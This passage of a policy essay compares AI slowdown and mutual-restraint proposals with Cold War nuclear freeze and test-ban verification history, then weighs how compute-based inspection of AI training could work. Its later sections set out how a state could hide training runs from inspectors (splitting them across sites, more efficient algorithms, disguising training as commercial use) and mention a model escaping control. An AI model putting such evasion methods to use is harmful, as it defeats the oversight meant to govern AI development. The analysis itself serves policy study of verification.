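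In the AI debate, Amodei faced the charge of one-sidedness despite Beijing's hostility, as Forsberg had despite the Freeze's demands on Moscow. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, accused Amodei of helping Beijing four days after his essay appeared. The *Global Times* had accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both accusations could be partly right if the slowdown helped China and the chip controls hurt it.

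The employees' letter met a similar response, although it proposed no slowdown. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* called it "unilateral technological disarmament", arguing that fear of AI has spread less in China and that nobody could inspect Chinese laboratories. The article compares the result to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts while China could let its emissions grow until about 2030. That comparison is a good argument against unequal deadlines, but the letter sets no deadlines. The objection about inspection is more relevant, but the signatories were asking for help developing technical tools that do not yet exist. A sceptic has to claim that such tools will never work, or that a government would make an agreement before they did.

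### Whether the condition gives the rival a veto

Some people who want to slow AI object to mutual restraint because, if America will pause only when China does, Beijing can prevent an American pause by refusing, however dangerous the technology becomes. This objection applies to both MIRI's draft and PauseAI's treaty. Their supporters can answer that a pause in one country would not remove a danger that another country was still creating, though it might delay the danger if the country that paused was ahead.

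ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and might not need an agreement with China. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter but would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Amodei's outside evaluators are another first step that needs nobody's permission, and admitting them barely slows a company down.

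Amodei's larger ambition, to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, is harder to reconcile with his condition that America keep its lead. Giving up a year of progress would erase the seven-month lead unless China also slowed considerably, and giving up two years would put America behind even if China slowed to half its pace. Amodei therefore needs either chip controls that lengthen the lead considerably or a Chinese slowdown. Beijing would have no formal veto over his plan, but the faster Chinese companies advanced, the less time American researchers would get.

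The chip controls could also make Chinese agreement less likely, because they give Beijing a reason to regard pacing as a way of keeping China behind. The United States could, however, offer to relax them in exchange for restraint. Amodei seems to want both controls and coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

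How large a lead the United States needs depends on what the lead is for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead concerns and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Until Amodei answers these questions, a company or a president could claim that any slowdown is too long to preserve the lead.

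The Democratic Party's 1984 platform avoided the veto by proposing that the United States stop first. On his first day in office, a Democratic president would begin temporary moratoria on nuclear tests and on testing and deploying new strategic missiles, and would maintain them for a fixed period as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union could have ended the moratoria by continuing its own tests and deployments, but it could not have prevented them from starting. The party's candidate, Walter Mondale, lost to Reagan that November, so the proposal was never tried. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped its own nuclear tests in 1985.

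### What mutual wording achieved in Congress

The Freeze received 76 more votes in the House in May 1983 than in August 1982. Its supporters attributed 20 to 30 of these votes to the midterm elections. Some of the rest came from members who had doubted the original proposal, and about 60 Republicans voted for the final version. But the amendments had given doubters so many reassurances that their votes are poor evidence that they had changed their minds about the Soviet Union.

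On 24 May, less than three weeks later, the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for testing the MX, which a freeze would have stopped. More than 80 of the 278 members who had supported the freeze resolution must have voted for the missile, even if all 186 of the missile's opponents had supported the resolution. A member could honestly want a mutual freeze and believe, as Reagan did, that new weapons would persuade Moscow to negotiate. But the resolution had let these members support restraint without giving up any American weapons.

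The Senate was less willing to go that far. On 31 October 1983 it voted 58 to 40 to set aside a Freeze amendment that Kennedy had attached to a bill on the debt ceiling. The 40 votes against doing so were fewer than the number of Democrats in the Senate. Several moderates preferred a "build-down", under which each country would at first have retired two old warheads for every new one it deployed. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep that proposal alive, but the margin exaggerates its support because its sponsors had already agreed to withdraw it. The build-down was as mutual as the Freeze but let America modernise its forces, which suggests that the moderates opposed the Freeze because it would stop modernisation, not because it meant dealing with Moscow.

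In December the campaign changed its strategy and asked Congress to withhold money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided that the Soviet Union halted the same activities. The United States still would not have to stop alone, but members of Congress could no longer support the Freeze and also vote for the MX missile. According to the National Academies, the Freeze lost supporters in Congress as a result.

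The AI proposals have not yet produced comparable evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* would not stop any particular model, and Amodei published the outline of his safety legislation only in November 2026. Mowshowitz lists the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei supports as part of his answer on China. Votes for them would show that Congress wants to restrict China's access to chips, but not that it would accept a slower pace for American companies.

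## Whether cheating could be detected

Critics who say that nobody could verify an agreement may mean that the rival could break it without anyone noticing, that a hidden violation could change the balance of power, or that a country that discovers a violation could fail to act on it. One of these claims can be true without the others, because inspectors may miss a violation too small to matter, or catch one that no government wants to punish.

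The longest dispute about detection was over underground nuclear tests. It began in 1958, when there was almost no data. Data from more than 1,500 later explosions showed how much each side had gotten right.

### Explosions and earthquakes

A nuclear test in the air scatters radioactive debris, and a test at sea sends sound through the water. A deep underground test may do neither, so other countries have to rely on the waves it sends through the ground, which are similar to those from earthquakes. The first fully contained underground test, Rainier, was held by the United States in Nevada in September 1957 and had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. Richards and Zavales (1996) estimate in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that about ten earthquakes as strong as Rainier occur each day.

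Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out whether they could police a test ban, with Rainier as their only example. They planned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake also pulls rock inwards in some directions, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But station staff could reverse the reading by swapping a few wires, so the Western experts refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

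The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The British suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a version of this system, for which N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gives a total of 170 to 180 posts. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that remained unclear, which the experts expected to number 20 to 100 a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* gives the monthly equivalent as two to eight.

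The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators presented data from new underground tests and said that the Geneva system would work only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, thought the new data much more reliable than Rainier's but warned that further tests could change the estimates again, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

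Part of Romney's error lay in the formula he used to convert between an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude *m*:

*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for Nevada and 2.5 for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, because signal strength depends on the local rock. Soviet tests were therefore much easier to detect than Romney believed. He also assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while seismologists now count about 7,500.

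### A bomb in a large hole

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, presented a theory that discouraged supporters of a ban even more. If a bomb went off in a large enough cavity, most of its energy would go into compressing the gas inside, and the surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking or melting. Latter calculated that this effect, which seismologists call decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 20-kiloton bomb would produce about the same signal as 70 tons of TNT.

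When Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, explained the theory in Geneva, the Soviet delegates seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They admitted that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Richards and Zavales give the first three figures in the table below. The two measurements come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

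| Year | Basis | How much weaker the signal becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **1959** | Latter's theory | Up to 300 times |
| **1959** | Berkner Panel of government advisers | About 10 times |
| **1963** | Romney's testimony to Congress | 200 times |
| **1966** | Sterling, an American test of 0.38 kilotons | About 72 times |
| **1976** | Soviet test of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, Kazakhstan | 12 to 15 times |

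The figure of 300 reflected a difference in rock as well as the effect of the hole. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960), a report on experiments with chemical explosives, still called 300 the best estimate, but the comparison was between a bomb in a salt cavity and one packed tightly into volcanic rock in Nevada. Scientists then believed that a tightly packed bomb would produce a signal about two and a half times weaker in salt than in that rock, so the hole itself would account for a factor of about 120. In December 1961 a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt produced a stronger signal than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada, so salt no longer appeared to weaken the signal.

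The Sterling test showed that decoupling, or muffling an explosion in a large cavity, works for a small bomb. The Soviet test at Azgir was too big for its 74-metre-wide cavity, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. To muffle five kilotons fully, a country would need a cavity about 900 metres down in salt and 73 metres across, big enough to hold a 20-storey building. It would also have to hide the digging and stop radioactive gas from leaking out. The National Research Council's seismologists concluded that secret tests of one to ten kilotons by this method were not credible for the countries that worried the United States. A test well below one kiloton is easier to hide.

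### The moratorium and the quarrel over inspections

The three nuclear powers stopped testing before they had agreed on how to detect cheating. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when he wanted treaty negotiations to begin, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Khrushchev accepted the date. The moratorium that followed rested on public statements, without a treaty or inspectors.

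The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its most extensive series of tests. Soviet scientists had obviously been preparing for some time, and a panel led by Bethe later concluded that they had done much of the research during the moratorium. The American government had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case Moscow took the purchase as a sign that the United States was about to resume testing. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later.

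Opponents of restraint had good reason to cite this episode, but the problem was the moratorium's narrow scope rather than detection. Nobody could miss the 58-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October. The moratorium had stopped explosions but left both sides free to design bombs and prepare to test them, which no seismograph could have recorded. An AI pause that covered only training runs would have the same gap, because researchers could keep improving their methods and resume from a better position.

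Negotiators bargained over how many visits to suspicious sites to allow. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By the end of 1962 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three. The Soviet government said inspectors would spy, while Western governments feared that a closed society could test nuclear weapons in secret.

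How much the difference mattered depended on how many tests a cheater would need. By then, better records had reduced the American estimate of unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. If one of 12 such events was a secret test and inspectors visited three at random, they would have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the test site. With one secret test a year for four years, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be 68 per cent. With nine inspections a year, they would have a 75 per cent chance of visiting the site of even a single test. A visit might still find nothing, but a weapons programme usually needs more than one test.

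The two governments also failed to agree on the number of unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union. American officials thought seven might be enough, and Soviet officials would accept three. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the planned system would detect most explosions down to one kiloton in granite but only down to 20 kilotons in loose soil. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty and probably could not have got that many for a complete ban.

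On 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also insist on a moratorium on underground tests. Each country could detect the banned tests with its own equipment, so the treaty signed that summer does not mention inspectors or control posts. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the only kind they did not know how to police, and both sides continued them.

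Seismologists developed a reliable way to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes too late for the 1963 test-ban negotiations. In the early 1960s they noticed that an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. In Nevada the difference averaged more than sixfold. Later work showed that 90 per cent of all seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and that surface waves could identify the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could detect and identify tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963.

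Seismology proved more capable than the pessimists had expected, although the method the optimists trusted worked very poorly. The Geneva experts had relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes, but background noise often hides that movement.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

In 1982 the Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had long refused to allow effective monitoring from its own territory. But on 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), set up three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The first began work on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes permanent sites in granite hills, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to shield the instruments from surface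 noise. Soviet staff would live there, and American scientists would visit. Three matching stations in Nevada and California would monitor the American test site.

According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the borehole instruments would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. Stations that close also record high-frequency waves, which fade over long distances and which decoupling hides less well. By the National Research Council's figures, decoupling a ten-kiloton explosion weakens its low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, but waves of ten cycles a second by a factor of only about 15.

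The Reagan administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring yields. But in August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests. The NRDC says its project influenced that vote by persuading moderates that the Soviet attitude to verification was changing. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure in the autumn.

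The project showed that the Soviet Union would admit foreign scientists and instruments to one of its most secret regions, but it could not show whether inspectors would be allowed to go wherever they wanted. Three stations around a known test site are also of limited use for detecting underground tests elsewhere.

### What monitors can detect now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as the Geneva experts wanted. The network also listens for sound in the air and the sea and samples the air for radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, says that the network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT and that it detected all six declared North Korean tests (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of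 the CTBTO*). That threshold is a tenth of the yield at which the Geneva system was supposed to work, and the network is more sensitive in some regions. The National Research Council says that it can detect a 15-ton explosion at Russia's Arctic test site.

Floyd was responding to an American accusation that China had held a secret test on 22 June 2020. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, an American official put its magnitude at about 2.75. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but he could not say what caused them. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places both well over 100 kilometres from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a seismic event at the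 site. An outside expert told NPR (2026) that nobody could confirm or rule out a test. China called the accusation groundless.

The National Research Council calculates that a fully muffled test of one to ten kilotons in salt would register a magnitude between 2.4 and 3.4, so an event of magnitude 2.75 could have been a hidden test. But the council also lists Lop Nur among the test sites without thick salt, and large cavities are harder to dig in other rock. An inspection might settle the matter, but nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force. It has not done so because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment meant to help the United States recognise muffled tests.

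### What inspectors could check in AI

Seismometers can't detect AI training as they can underground nuclear tests, but training a frontier model takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore start by counting most new chips at a handful of plants, although China would have to open its own plants too. They would also need a list of the chips already in use. If smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the first list would probably have large gaps.

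A trusted computer could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question from nearby and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This test could show that a chip had moved to another continent, but not that it had moved across a city.

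Satellites can photograph large data centres, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. The electricity supply limits how much computing a data centre can do, but inspectors would need records from inside to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and that developers record the data and steps used between snapshots. An inspector could then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training and check whether it led from one snapshot to the next.

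Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six largely independent ways of checking rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One builds security features into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a determined cheat. AI verification is roughly where seismic detection of nuclear tests was in 1958, with a plausible design but very little experience of using it.

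### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and wants to finish in 90 days. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 delivers in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in that time, and the run needs about 160,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs roughly 225 megawatts, as much as 180,000 American homes use.

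A project of that size would be hard to hide. The table shows how quickly the figures fall when the assumptions change.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| **5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days** | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| **The same run spread over a year** | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| **The same run in 90 days at ten equal sites** | 16,000 at each site | 22 MW at each site |
| **The same result in 90 days with algorithms eight times as efficient** | 20,000 | 28 MW |
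| **10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, the limit in MIRI's draft** | 320 | 0.45 MW |

Better algorithms are the most persistent difficulty. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, it would halve three times in two years, giving the eightfold improvement in the table. An agreement with a fixed limit on compute would therefore permit more capable models every year.

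Developers can also split a training run across several sites. The chips in a run constantly exchange results, which favours putting them in one place, but newer methods let distant groups of chips communicate less often. A 22-megawatt site would attract much less attention than a 225-megawatt one.

Much of a model's ability now comes from training after the first large run. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time producing answers, so from outside the work resembles ordinary commercial use. A developer could also start from someone else's published model and skip the first run. To address these problems, MIRI's draft sets a very low limit and requires owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. This would cover a 320-chip run, but it would require monitoring far more sites than a limit aimed only at the largest models.

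Nuclear tests became easier to detect over time because seismologists' instruments improved while the number of earthquakes stayed about the same. AI inspectors would have to look for shrinking training runs amid a growing amount of commercial computing. They would have a better chance of catching a country that wanted the world's strongest model, since that usually takes the most compute, than one content to reach last year's level.

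How easily cheating could be detected also depends on the kind of restraint. Herbert Scoville, who had described the Geneva conference in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, argued in 1982 that a freeze on everything would be easier to verify than a ceiling that let some programmes continue. If every missile factory has to close, any sign of work at one is suspicious. By the same reasoning, a halt to large training runs would be easier to check than Amodei's limits on the speed of progress, which would require inspectors to measure how fast a company was progressing. The advantage is smaller in AI, because data centres would stay open to run existing models.

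Governments may object to inspection for the reason the Soviet Union gave in the 1950s, that inspectors could be spies. An inspector with access to a model's weights could steal them. Equipment that reported only the size of a training run would reduce that danger, if both governments trusted whoever built it. The critic of the employees' letter who said that nobody could inspect Chinese laboratories may be right for now. The stations in Kazakhstan show that a secretive government can change its position, but the Soviet Union allowed them only 28 years after the Geneva conference.

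### Whether a missed violation would matter

The Federation of American Scientists considered a comprehensive freeze verifiable, and its *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) argued that a small hidden violation would make little difference. It estimated that the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and that each side could deliver at least that much even after a surprise attack. The Heritage Foundation credited the Soviet Union with about 7,500 strategic warheads. Another 100 built in secret would have increased that arsenal by little more than one per cent, and the United States could still have devastated the Soviet Union in return.

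Heritage's better objection was about quality. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried in its silo, or whether new software had made it more accurate, and accuracy mattered more than numbers to anyone worried about a first strike. The federation replied that a new or greatly modified missile needed 20 to 30 test flights, which American radars and listening posts would observe, but it admitted that smaller modifications would be considerably harder to detect. Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, described a similar difficulty with nuclear tests in 1962, when he said that tests too small to detect would still let Soviet scientists study most of the important principles of weapons development.

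The federation's argument is weaker for AI, because one hidden model might matter more than 100 hidden warheads. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it at almost no cost. If the model could speed up AI research, a short secret lead might grow, and a rival's older models, however many it had, would not offset that lead the way submarines offset a few extra missiles. A model that escaped control could harm every country, including those that had kept the agreement.

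It is uncertain how much more a violation would matter. A model six months ahead of its rivals may bring only a modest advantage, and its owner would still need many chips to run enough copies to change an economy or a war. Using the model widely might also expose the violation. If the danger is losing control of AI, a government that cheats also risks its own destruction, but that risk deters only governments that believe in the danger.

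The more a cheater would gain from an unnoticed violation, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Let *q* be the chance of getting caught, *G* the gain from cheating unnoticed and *L* the loss if caught. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, so detection deters a cheater when *q* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is a quarter of the loss, the chance of detection must be above 20 per cent. If the gain is four times the loss, it must be above 80 per cent.

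Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, said that American officials described anything below a 50 per cent chance of detection as "low confidence", but that a Soviet planner would probably find a slightly less than even chance of discovery "prohibitively high". He was probably right about cheating that would add only a few missiles. But someone who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has to demand a much higher chance of detection, and current AI verification cannot provide it.

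### After someone finds a violation

Brown's planner fears discovery only if he expects a response. The Federation of American Scientists thought the United States would respond to cheating by renewing the arms race with special force and rejecting further agreements for a long time. Moscow would then lose the restraint on American weapons that had been its reason for signing the treaty.

The Heritage Foundation expected much less. It said that when American officials raised apparent Soviet violations of the first SALT agreements in the commission set up for such disputes, the Soviet representatives denied them and the Americans eventually let the matter drop. It argued that a government that wants to keep an agreement will persuade itself that the other side is complying. The record is more mixed than either account. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke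 the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, when it admitted it and promised to dismantle the radar. Washington pressed its complaint throughout and stayed in the treaty.

A country also needs to be able to respond to cheating. After its experience in 1961, the American military supported the 1963 treaty only if the government kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its monitoring. A country that slowed its AI development could keep its chips and research teams ready to speed up, but it would have less time to respond than the nuclear planners did. The federation thought it would take at least two or three years to build secret replacements for closed warhead factories, whereas the training run in the worked example lasts 90 days. If inspectors took a month to notice the run and their governments spent two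 more months debating a response, the training would be finished by the time they decided.

Ambiguous evidence may be more common than proof. In 1997, reports based on government leaks suggested that Russia had conducted a secret nuclear test. *Anatomy of a False Alarm* (Sykes 1997), a seismologist's review of the case, rejects the claim. According to the journal's introduction, the correction got far less attention than the alarm. More sensitive instruments record more small earthquakes, so they can produce more false alarms. AI inspectors would face the same problem if they saw an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, because most such rises would have a commercial explanation.

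An unproved accusation can also serve a government that wants to abandon restraint. The American official who accused China in February 2026 mentioned President Trump's announcement on nuclear testing immediately before he raised the alleged Chinese test, and Beijing replied that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The evidence was two faint signals, which were not enough to prove either side's case.

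## The claim that both sides would lose

A government gains by cheating only if winning is worth something. Some campaigners have therefore set aside the dispute over inspectors and challenged the premise that the rival's victory is the worst possible outcome. They argue that neither country can win if the technology would destroy both. The shared-disaster game is based on this reasoning, which holds even if the rival is as hostile as opponents of restraint believe.

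### Fallout and the manifesto

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometres away. All 23 men on board became ill, and one died that September. Less than two weeks after the test, Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet prime minister, said that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. Other Soviet leaders objected, because party doctrine held that only capitalism would perish, and Malenkov retracted the statement by the end of April.

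The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same point in London on 9 July 1955, in a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that fallout from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked people to stop looking for steps that would bring their own side victory, because "there no longer are such steps". Russell was hard to dismiss as a friend of Moscow, because in the late 1940s he had suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who also signed, was easier to dismiss this way because he was a communist and president of the World Peace Council.

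The Russell-Einstein Manifesto gave governments a reason not to fight a nuclear war, but that reason alone did not show that they should stop building nuclear weapons. Most supporters of the weapons agreed that a war would be a disaster and argued that fear of it kept the peace. Disarmers also had to show that a larger or more accurate arsenal made war more likely, which was why Forsberg focused so much on missiles that could destroy other missiles.

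### Nuclear winter

A military planner could still imagine winning with a surprise attack. The attacker would destroy most of the enemy's missiles and bombers, keep enough weapons in reserve to threaten its cities, and demand surrender. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated what the smoke and dust from such an attack would do to the climate. Their results suggested that the attacker might not survive even if the attack succeeded.

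The method came from the study of volcanoes. Sagan (1983) recalled in *Parade* magazine that Pollack and Toon had worked out the cooling that volcanic dust should cause, usually a fraction of a degree, and that measurements after eruptions agreed well with their results. For a nuclear war, the group chose the number, size and targets of the explosions, estimated how much smoke and dust they would produce, and calculated how much sunlight would reach the ground.

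The main scenario was a war of 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a little under two fifths of the American and Soviet arsenals. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan's 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the scenario's assumptions about fire. In 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities, ten grams of material would burn per square centimetre, and 1.1 per cent of it would rise as smoke. In 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, 1.5 grams would burn per square centimetre, and 3.6 per cent would rise as smoke. That comes to about 137 million tonnes of smoke, and Sagan thought severe effects on the climate would begin at about 100 million tonnes.

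According to the summary of *Nuclear winter* (1983), the group's paper in *Science*, a war of several thousand megatons could reduce average daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In the most surprising scenario, 1,000 fairly small warheads totalling only 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the arsenals, would set fire to the centres of 100 cities and keep temperatures below freezing for months. Even an attack on missile silos that started no fires would raise enough dust to cool the land temporarily by about as much as an Ice Age. By comparison, the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1 °C and ruined the following summer in Europe and America.

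Sagan estimated very roughly that 500 to 2,000 warheads could trigger a nuclear winter, while a convincing surprise attack on the other side's weapons would need between 2,200 and 4,500. He concluded that such an attack would be "tantamount to national suicide", even if the victim never fired back. The vulnerability of American silos worried Reagan's officials, but if Sagan was right, it mattered much less than they thought, because Moscow could not have profited from destroying the silos.

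Sagan also saw that a government might escape this conclusion without disarming, by building small, very accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. These would start few fires and raise little high-altitude dust, and he warned that they would be ideal for a first strike. Fear of a shared disaster can lead engineers to look for, and possibly find, a safer way to win.

### The Soviet calculations and the milder estimates

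Soviet scientists reached similar results. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran a simulation that modeled air moving around the globe, whereas the American one modeled only vertical movement. Sagan reports that 40 days after their simulated war, temperatures had fallen by 15 to more than 40 °C across a region that stretched from Chad to Novosibirsk and included India and Pakistan, which had not fought. He called the simulation very crude. It was also not fully independent of American research, because Aleksandrov had adapted an American climate model and relied on similar guesses about smoke.

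Those guesses were the weakest part of the work. If half as much burned material had turned into smoke in the American scenario, the total would have been under 70 million tonnes, below Sagan's threshold. The American model also left out the oceans, which hold heat and warm the land around them. Sagan thought winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, but other effects he had left out could prolong it.

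In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published *Nuclear winter reappraised*. Using a model that included oceans, winds and rain, they found that summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes would fall by about 12 °C on average. They said this was more like autumn than winter, and considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely. Four years later the original five scientists also lowered their estimates, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*.

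The lower figures weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim that nobody would win. Sagan had written that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would be enough to wipe out American wheat and maize. The World Health Organization estimated that a large war could immediately kill up to 1.1 billion people, even without a change in the weather.

More recent studies disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where it can block sunlight for years. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise that high to cool the world much. Climate scientists who had long worked with Toon replied that the simulation had too little fuel to burn. In 2022 some of them estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people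 after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

Congress ordered a review, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute, and Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists are still divided. The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. It found that each step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty, and that fires and human behaviour are especially hard to predict. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries could now use. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, which is the upper end of the range in which Sagan expected trouble to begin.

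### What Reagan and Gorbachev took from it

In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Sagan announced the nuclear winter results a year and a half later, so they cannot have taught Reagan that such a war was unwinnable. But he did take them seriously. In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, he recalled a summer that a volcano had ruined and asked what a whole nuclear war would do. He said that reputable scientists were warning that such a war could end in "no victory for anyone".

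Reagan still opposed a freeze. He wanted a defence against missiles, which he had proposed in March 1983, and new weapons to make the Soviet Union bargain. The Pentagon told Congress in March 1985 that the findings on nuclear winter supported both policies, since they made it more important to deter a war or shoot down the missiles. A president could therefore accept Sagan's climate findings and still reject his views on arms.

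Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, gave nuclear winter more credit. He told an interviewer in 2000 that the Russian and American models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. This is direct testimony, but he gave it 15 years later, and he also had economic reasons to cut military spending. He later described the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station as the event that opened his eyes.

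In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva and included Reagan's sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won in their joint statement. Neither country stopped building weapons as a result. The belief that both sides would lose seems to have made the leaders more willing to talk, without helping them decide what to agree on.

### The "suicide race" in AI

In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the contest to build AGI a suicide race. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race would lose as soon as either built AGI, because neither would be able to control it.

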